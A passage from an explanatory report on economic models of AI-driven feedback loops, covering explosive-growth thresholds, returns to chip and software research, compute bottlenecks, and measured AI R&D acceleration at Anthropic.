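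Each of the four effects adds to AI labour, through more chips, better chips or better software. If together they add more than the initial 1%, the next round of the loop starts from a bigger increase.

The condition doesn't depend on the share of output that people invest or the size of research budgets. A country that invests more will grow faster for a while, but in this model it faces the same threshold as one that invests less.

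### How much automation it takes

Davidson and colleagues estimate the returns to research from historical data, which turns the condition into roughly

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

If AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector, a 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of about 0.75%, which in turn leads to one of 0.57%, and the effect fades. If AI does 15% of the tasks in every sector, the 1% increase leads to a further increase of 1.13%, and the effect grows.

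The thresholds depend heavily on where the automation happens:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| All sectors equally | 13% |

General research is missing from the table because automating all of it adds only 0.53, which is never enough alone.

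The figure for software research sits exactly at the borderline because the calibration sets r_S at about 1. With slightly lower returns, even full automation of software research would not be enough. But a little automation elsewhere makes a large difference. If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the total is

0.05 + 1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 ≈ 1.33

Growth is then explosive, and in the paper's simulation of this case output becomes infinite within six years. If AI does only half of software research and still 5% of everything else, the total is about 0.83 and growth settles at a steady rate. Growth becomes explosive when AI does more than about two-thirds of software research. In both cases, automating 5% of hardware research contributes as much to the total as automating a quarter of software research.

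*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by the same authors (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues), describes a hardware research task as having about ten times the impact of a task in producing final goods. The formula gives five times. Ten is roughly the ratio between hardware research and general research.

The summary also reports that growth rises steeply near the threshold. AI would have to do 8% of all tasks to double the long-run growth rate of output, and only five percentage points more would make growth explosive. Even past the threshold, according to the summary, output may take many decades to take off if the total is only slightly above 1.

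### How good is the evidence on chip research?

The weight of 5 on hardware research affects these thresholds more than any other number. It comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compared progress in computer chips with the research that produced it.

They measured progress using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is continuous growth of about 35% a year. They measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment manufacturers, then dividing it by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8% a year. When progress and effort both grow steadily, the returns to research are the growth rate of progress divided by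 the growth rate of effort, or 35 / 6.8, which is about 5.

Bloom and colleagues are better known for the more pessimistic part of this result, that doubling the density of a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The two findings are compatible, because ideas for better chips have become much harder to find only after the industry found so many of them, and each doubling of effort has still produced about five doublings of density.

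Research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not increased. The 2020 version of the paper puts the returns to this research at about 0.32. Dividing this by a labour share of about 0.6 gives the weight of 0.53 on general research.

The estimate for chips depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and putting each one into the 2026 condition changes the thresholds as follows:

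| Research counted | Yearly growth in effort | r_H | Threshold, hardware research only | Threshold, all sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6.8% | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Only the part related to semiconductors, judged by patents | 4.8% | 7.3 | 14% | 10% |
| A broader measure that gives conglomerates less weight | 7.6% | 4.6 | 22% | 14% |
| Intel only | 13.6% | 2.6 | 39% | 20% |

The Intel figure is the least useful, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and much of the increase reflects the growth of one company. Without that figure, the threshold for all sectors stays between 10% and 14%.

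There are other reasons to think 5 might be too high. Bloom and colleagues assumed that Moore's law continued at a constant 35%. As they point out, any slowdown would strengthen their case that ideas are getting harder to find, but it would also lower r_H. Their calculation also attributes gains from outside ideas to chip researchers. If a discovery in materials science improves chips, for example, chip researchers look more productive than they were. This matters for predicting what more chip research would achieve, though it didn't matter for Bloom and colleagues, who were looking for a decline.

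Transistor density is also only a proxy for the cheap computation that AI developers need. Davidson's 2023 estimate for graphics processors did use computation per dollar, and its result of 5.2 is reassuring. But the estimate also divides one historical trend by another, so it shares many of the same weaknesses.

A further problem is that research spending includes laboratories and machines, which AI can't replace by thinking. The 2025 three-loop analysis cut its estimate from 5 to 3 for this reason, while the 2026 condition applies the full 5 to automated tasks. With a weight of 3, AI would have to do a third of hardware research, or 18% of the tasks in all sectors, although some of the difference would disappear if higher output paid for more equipment.

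None of the data comes from a period like the one the model describes. Chip research effort doubled about once a decade between 1971 and 2014, whereas AI might multiply it many times in a few years. The data supports the claim that hardware research has higher returns than most other research, but it is weak evidence of how long those returns would last.

### Chip factories as ordinary investment

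In the 2026 model, the quantity of chips grows only through investment. Chip production is therefore part of the economic loop, and the condition has no separate term for building factories.

If robots took over all the work of building and running chip factories, and this work made up 1% of the economy's production, f_Y in the condition would rise by 0.01. It would rise by the same amount if robots took over an equal amount of work in hairdressing. In reality, automating chip factories would increase the supply of chips much more directly. Like the 2023 framework, the model therefore understates what AI could achieve by concentrating on chip production.

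In another way, the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that factories can turn any amount of extra money into chips. The condition is the same whether a factory takes four months or four years to build. In GATE, by contrast, rapid expansion is expensive. GATE's summary lists physical limits on building computing power among the factors that will determine how fast growth could accelerate.

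The condition also assumes that spending on chips grows in line with output, but so far it has grown much faster. According to the summary, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which required companies to spend a growing share of their money on it. That share can't rise forever, and the condition describes what happens after it stops rising.

The economic loop could still be very powerful if AI and robots did all the work of production. In that case, f_Y would be 1, and machines could build more machines without needing human labour. Even a small contribution from research would then make growth explosive. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

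### What happens with bottlenecks

The 13% threshold depends on the optimistic assumption that enough AI labour on a few tasks can always make up for a shortage of people on the tasks they still do. The condition uses the same kind of Cobb-Douglas formula as the simplified version of the 2023 framework, L^(1−f) × C^f. If AI does 13% of tasks, 100 times as much AI labour raises total labour by about 80%, and a million times as much raises it sixfold. Under this formula, total labour has no upper limit as AI labour grows.

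Davidson's 2023 simulations used a formula with bottlenecks, where ρ is −0.5. Under this formula, unlimited AI labour on 13% of tasks could raise the total by only about 50%.

Bottlenecks also weaken the feedback loop as it runs. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research and initially does as much on each task as people do. A 1% increase in AI labour then adds 0.2% to research effort, which is just enough to reach the threshold. But once AI does 100 times as much on each of its tasks as people do on theirs, another 1% increase adds only about 0.024%. That is almost 90% less, even though AI still does a fifth of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening".

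In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that such "weak links" will moderate the growth explosion. They examined how automation has contributed to growth in important sectors of the American economy and found that, task by task, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. In their account, automation has helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines.

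*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay about Jones and Tonetti's paper, reports that the paper puts output only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI, but respond that AI can keep taking over new tasks. In the hardware example, the loop would return to its original strength if AI did about 71% of the tasks, instead of 20%, by the time it was doing 100 times as much on each one. After that, each further hundredfold increase in AI's work on each task would require the share of tasks left to people to shrink about tenfold.

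The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how quickly AI will remove bottlenecks, and less about whether bottlenecks exist. Davidson and colleagues prove that automation can overcome the dampening if it is fast enough, but the 13% threshold is not evidence that it will be. The threshold is best read as a minimum for an economy in which the remaining human tasks never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues themselves describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

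### Finding the loops on a graph

Cunningham and colleagues build on the 2026 network model and offer a way to read such conditions off a diagram. Each point on the diagram is a quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency or AI capability. An arrow from one point to another means the first quantity affects the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%.

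A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up work on algorithms by 0.8%, then the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

Algorithms also affect their own progress directly, because each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose that, apart from any help from AI, 1% better algorithms raise researchers' progress by 0.7%. This is less than the 1% needed for steady growth, so ideas are getting harder to find. But the strengths of the two loops add up to 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates.

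The same rule explains the terms in the network model's condition. For hardware, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f_H percent, each 1% increase in effort makes chips r_H percent better, and each 1% improvement in chips adds 1% to AI labour. Multiplying these three effects gives f_H × r_H.

Breaking a loop into its links also shows how it can fail. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computation by 45%. Even making it infinitely efficient reduces the total by only 50%, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its natural limit. For example,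 code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

### The extra condition for economic loops

With a fixed supply of computing power and data, only the software loop and the direct effect of past discoveries matter. Cunningham and colleagues then let AI raise output, which pays for more of both. Progress now accelerates if

p × a / (1 − s) + y × (t + d) + y × a × (x + k) / (1 − s) > 1

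All the letters are elasticities:

| Letter | Effect of a 1% increase in | On |
|---|---|---|
| s | Algorithmic efficiency | Further algorithmic progress, directly |
| a | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| p | AI capability | Algorithmic progress |
| y | AI capability | Output |
| t, d | Training computation, data | AI capability |
| x, k | Computation for experiments, computation for running AI researchers | Algorithmic progress |

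The first term is the software loop. In the second, more capable AI earns money for larger training runs and more data, which make AI more capable without new algorithms. In the third, the money AI earns pays for experiments and AI researchers, which produce better algorithms.

Three weak loops can be enough together. In an invented example that leaves out data, s is 0.5, a and t are 1, p is 0.35, y is 0.2, x is 0.3 and k is 0.1. The software loop then contributes 0.7, training 0.2 and research 0.16, for a total of 1.06. If AI had no effect on output, y would be zero and the total would be only 0.7.

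The condition applies in this form only if past discoveries and the training loop are each too weak to cause acceleration on their own. It also assumes that stocks of computation and data respond one-for-one to output. Like the network model, it therefore leaves out the adjustment costs of building more chips.

Researchers know little about y. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three years.

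But y can also describe a single AI company, with its budget in place of the world's output. More capable AI can then have a large, immediate effect on y, because investors provide most of the money and respond to expected profits as well as current revenue. An economic loop could therefore be strong inside the AI industry but weak in the wider economy. It would also be vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence.

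Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the model without economic loops, mainly for simplicity and because they expect larger economic loops to be slower. Their rough estimate puts the software loop currently below the threshold. Calibrating the full condition would require five more elasticities. They also leave a separate hardware research sector to future work, so their model lacks the loop with the largest weight in the network model.

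## Is the software loop strong enough, and can it run without more chips?

In the network model, the returns to software research are at the threshold for acceleration, but takeoff modellers disagree about this number more than about any other. They also disagree about whether it would hold if AI labour multiplied while the stock of chips for experiments stayed the same.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

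Researchers usually estimate r for software as they do for chips, by comparing the growth rates of progress and research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI applied this idea to several fields in a 2024 survey of methods. They estimated returns of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, judging efficiency by how much data the AI needs. The 2025 three-loop analysis drew on their figures for chess, image recognition and other software.

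The ranges around these figures are wide. For image recognition, Forethought's estimate of 1.4 has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The true uncertainty is larger, because the estimate measures research effort by the number of researchers, whose average ability may have changed as the field grew. The estimate also covers the compute needed to train a system, but the compute needed to run one determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that the returns for language models were at least as high.

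Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If r is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, the probability that it is above 1 is only about 58%.

Estimates that count only researchers may also be too high, because some of the progress came from a growing supply of chips for experiments. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient in a year in which a company employs 50% more researchers and uses four times as many chips for experiments. Counting only the researchers gives an r of 1.7. But if researchers and chips matter equally, the combined input has grown about 2.4-fold, and the returns to both together are only about 0.8. In a software loop with a fixed stock of chips, only the labour half of the input can grow, so the relevant figure is half of that, or about 0.4.

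Chips for AI research really have multiplied this quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year the number of staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold, while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computation for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues count both labour and chips in a calibration from September 2026. In their version, the software loop sustains its own acceleration if

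returns to research × effect of software on capability × effect of capability on research effort > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 because they assume software efficiency and the combined research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has added about 6.5 points to the index, so making software 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points.

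Almost no data exists on the third number, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%. At that threshold, a 1% improvement in software adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by about 1%, and that improves software by another 1%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

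The actual gain seems to have been less than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have multiplied productivity more than ninefold.

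Even 9% may be too high for this period. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the fourfold figure would mean the AI was as valuable as having all employees do everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. The essay considers this very unlikely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research effort also rises by less than staff speed up, because experiments still need chips.

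An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

The threshold itself depends on how fast software has been improving. They list several estimates, and putting each into their formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives the following results:

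| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small runs | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest runs | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training, main estimate | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

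With the last estimate, even a 9% gain per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI coders had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster, the same progress implies lower returns and a higher threshold. The calibration is therefore more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether the loop has reached the threshold.

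### Limits on parallel research

Standard growth models also assume that a company can always put more researchers to work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this implausible. Unlike a duplicate factory, which doubles output, a research team that duplicates another team's work discovers nothing new. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

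Some of those tasks must also happen in order. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model, meaning the tools that let many researchers work at once, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. For example, a company might be able to run a million AI researchers but coordinate only 10,000 of them productively. Better software that let it run two million would not speed up research until its coordination tools improved.

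The outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual threshold still applies. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If they improve even more slowly, automation might raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

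In this model, an r below 1 still rules out a software explosion, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. Historical data can't settle whether an explosion would occur because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know and share their code and records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, which reduces the value of having many. The limit applies less if AI becomes more intelligent rather than more numerous. Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, and objects mainly to predicting when it will happen from the returns to research alone.

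An experiment at METR gives some early evidence on how far extra AI labour helps. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for speed contests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars. They may have run out of easy ideas, so the result doesn't isolate Trammell's limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, which would separate the two explanations.

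### Why AI researchers might need more chips

Even well-coordinated researchers need chips to test their ideas. The compute objection is that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop a software explosion no matter how much AI labour was available.

Its force depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental chips, σ (sigma). If chips become 1% more expensive relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to chips by about σ%. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits what the other can achieve. When σ is above 1, either can largely replace the other.

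If labour and chips start out equally important, the usual formula is

speed of progress = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and C is the computation available for experiments, both measured relative to today. The exponent ρ, which earlier models used to combine different tasks, equals 1 − 1/σ. With C fixed at 1, the formula gives these speeds, compared with today's:

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
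|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 times | 270 times | No limit |

Epoch AI supported the objection with an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Epoch argued that if the same value applied to AI research, a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

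Davidson answers this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but is unsure where the tenfold figure came from and focuses on the ceiling of about six times today's speed. The formula suggests one explanation, which is that the loop weakens long before progress reaches its ceiling, as in the network model with bottlenecks. If r is 1.2 at today's mix of labour and chips, it falls to 1 once labour has grown about 2.3-fold if σ is 0.71, or fivefold if σ is 0.83. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, full automation multiplies research labour 900-fold, which would reduce r to about 0.5 from the start, so progress would slow after the initial jump.

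### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, not chips themselves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so the imbalance in the previous calculation does not get worse.

Sceptics can respond that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs show what works in those runs, and that a fixed stock of chips can support only a fixed number of these experiments. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The number of experiments near that size must therefore have fallen, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that the number of such experiments did not strictly limit progress in the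 past, although research labour was not growing 900-fold at the time.

The same question explains why the one direct attempt to measure σ gave conflicting results. Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and compared changes in the relative price of labour and computation with changes in how much of each the companies used. When they counted all computation equally, labour and computation looked like substitutes. When they instead measured computation by how many experiments it could support at close to the size of the largest models, the two looked like complements.

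For example, if a company gets ten times as many chips while its largest training run becomes 20 times as large, its experimental resources grow tenfold in the first version but halve in the second. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and note that nobody knows whether experiments need more computation as training runs grow.

Davidson also argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They usually rely on data in which the ratio of labour to machinery varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change the equivalent ratio by several orders of magnitude. Most also measure effects over only a year or so. Estimates over longer periods find values of σ closer to 1, perhaps because companies learn to use a new mix of inputs. AI researchers that think quickly might make the same adjustment in days.

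Manufacturing data also shows the effect of more workers rather than better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. The median answer was six times, which would exceed the ceiling in the table for a σ of 0.71. But these answers are guesses about a situation nobody has observed.

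Davidson also argues that the implied ceilings are too low to believe. If a company had trillions of superintelligent researchers, they could make every part of its software more efficient, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible and doubts one below 30 times. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could defend a low ceiling.

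Developers might also find a route that needs few large experiments, such as better tools around existing models or AI-generated training data. The objection holds only if chips limit every such route.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1), and that chips would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages. The second conclusion may be too optimistic even if the first is right. At 1,000 times today's labour, progress is already three times as fast with a σ of 1 as with a σ of 0.83. Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on where σ falls in this range, unless more efficient software supplies enough extra experiments. Davidson is cautious overall, however, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

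### Algorithms that pay off only in large training runs

Chips might hold back software for a reason that has nothing to do with experiments. Like the transformer, many past advances helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is now AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Suppose A and T are both 100, so that C is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because there isn't enough computation to take advantage of the better algorithms. Doubling T as well raises C to 40,000. In such a world, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms that would be useless until more chips arrived.

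But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because companies kept buying more chips and wanted methods that used them well. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small runs, as university laboratories already do. Historical data can't show how well this search would go, because the leading companies have not faced a long chip shortage.

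Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied how slower growth in computing power would affect the length of the tasks AI can complete. Their model assumes that investment in computing power produces algorithmic progress and that AI's own research adds nothing beyond that. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, algorithmic progress would fade too, however capable the AI was. They state that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion. It may be reasonable for the years before AI does much research, but it means their forecast is not evidence that the software loop is weak.

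### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The first detailed outside study of AI's effect on a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

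The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading.

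Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Before the assessment, the writer Ramez Naam had questioned Anthropic's scores by trying to convert Claude Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's sudden improvement, explains the concern that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks. It adds that Mythos Preview may have used more computation than the trend would predict, in which case progress could later return to a slower pace.

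METR's study addresses part of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview. But the unreleased models in METR's data continued the faster trend, which makes a one-time jump less likely. METR is also confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. The doubt about internal scores is harder to dismiss because the main estimate still relies on Anthropic's index.

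Training is only one use of computation, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If the company's research computation follows its earlier trend, AI must make labour about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of progress. If the company has twice as much research computation as that trend would give it, AI must make labour only twice as productive. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra computation reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

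METR's result is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence that the software loop could run on its own, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout the study. If researchers' higher productivity led the company to buy more chips, part of the acceleration came from an economic loop inside the company.

### How efficiently AI uses experiments

AI could reduce its need for chips by learning more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and training small language models. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did the programming in every run. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the paper compared the model's results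 with the best human attempt at each task.

Researchers measured how much chip time a model needed to match an expert's result. If the expert used 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

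This matters for the compute objection because doubling efficiency in the test has the same effect as making the chip twice as fast. It also suggests that taste is improving faster than the AI Futures Model assumes. Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Taste would then almost double with each doubling of effective compute, compared with a quarter of a doubling in the AI Futures Model's median estimate. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into that model, the chance that improving taste alone could sustain acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

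The models' final results have not accelerated in the same way. Performance, measured by the best score each model reached in the full 40 hours, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Recent models have therefore become much faster at reaching an expert's result, but their ability to go beyond it has not improved as sharply. A software explosion would require both kinds of progress, because AI would soon have to improve on methods that no expert had found.

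AI models that think for longer between experiments may need less chip time for those experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 do this, it used chips about 1.4 times as efficiently and cost 53% more to run. The uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes zero. The extra thinking also runs on chips, so it saves computation only if the experiments it replaces would have used more.

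The test favours AI in some ways, because its tasks are small and give quick, clear scores, while real research often has no reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. Unlike the strongest human researchers, models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. The difference in spending, however, works against AI. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a model with an equal budget might do considerably better.

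Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Most adjusted or combined published methods, a few changed a method's structure, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the test can't show whether AI is worse than people at inventing one. But if future progress depends on new ideas rather than better combinations of old ones, the three-month doubling time may not last.

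## How long each loop takes to complete

A better training method helps AI research only once a company has trained a model with it, and a better chip design helps only once a factory has made the chips. These delays limit how quickly progress can build on itself, even if the returns to research are high.

### The waits in each loop

Davidson and colleagues estimated the main wait in each loop for their 2025 analysis. The table adds Huxiu's figures for chip design and the construction times behind GATE's adjustment costs:

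| Loop | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Change the tools around a model, or train it a little further | Days to weeks |
| Software | Train a new model | About 3 months |
| Chip technology | Design a chip | 9 to 24 months |
| Chip technology | Bring new technology into existing factories | Months |
| Chip technology | Make a stock of the new chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Build a factory | 1.6 to 2.2 years |
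| Chip production | Build the machines that equip it | Years, if suppliers must expand first |

The three-month figure for training a new model is probably now too low for the largest models. Epoch AI studied 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found in July 2025 that training time was growing 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that took three months in March 2025 would have taken more than five by the end of 2026. Companies have had good reason to accept longer runs, which account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

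Training runs are only worth extending up to a point, because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Epoch estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that computation per dollar grows 1.35-fold. Together, these gains make each dollar spent on training go about four times as far each year, a continuous growth rate of 140%. The longest worthwhile run is one year divided by 1.4, or about nine months, and Epoch expects training runs to reach this limit around 2027.

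The same arithmetic suggests that an intelligence explosion would shorten training runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest run worth doing would fall to about one month, because a model trained for longer would be out of date by the time it was finished.

A new chip has to be designed, then the factory has to be prepared, and then a useful stock has to be made. Suppose these stages take nine, three and nine months, for a total of 21 months. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would still be about 13 months. Companies can overlap some of this work by designing the next chip while factories make the current one, but the AI that does the designing still can't use the new chips until they are made. Some hardware research takes far longer. For example, Ord says that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits,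 could take decades.

The construction times for factories come from past projects, and expansion can take longer if equipment is scarce, as ASML's lithography machines already are. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time for obtaining it. On the trend at the time of the analysis, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. The chip production loop could therefore slow down as it grows, unless AI shortens construction times.

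### Cycles instead of continuous growth

Most takeoff models use continuous equations, in which a gain in AI capability immediately speeds up research. If returns are high enough, capability in such a model becomes infinite on a particular date, called a singularity. Ord argues that this result depends on ignoring the time each loop takes to complete.

He calls the time it takes to go around a feedback loop once its generation time, a term from the study of populations and disease. Suppose an AI system starts with a capability of 1, each cycle takes three months, and each cycle adds the square of the current capability:

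| Months | Capability | Doubling time during the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 1.9 months |
| 9 | 42 | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1,806 | 17 days |

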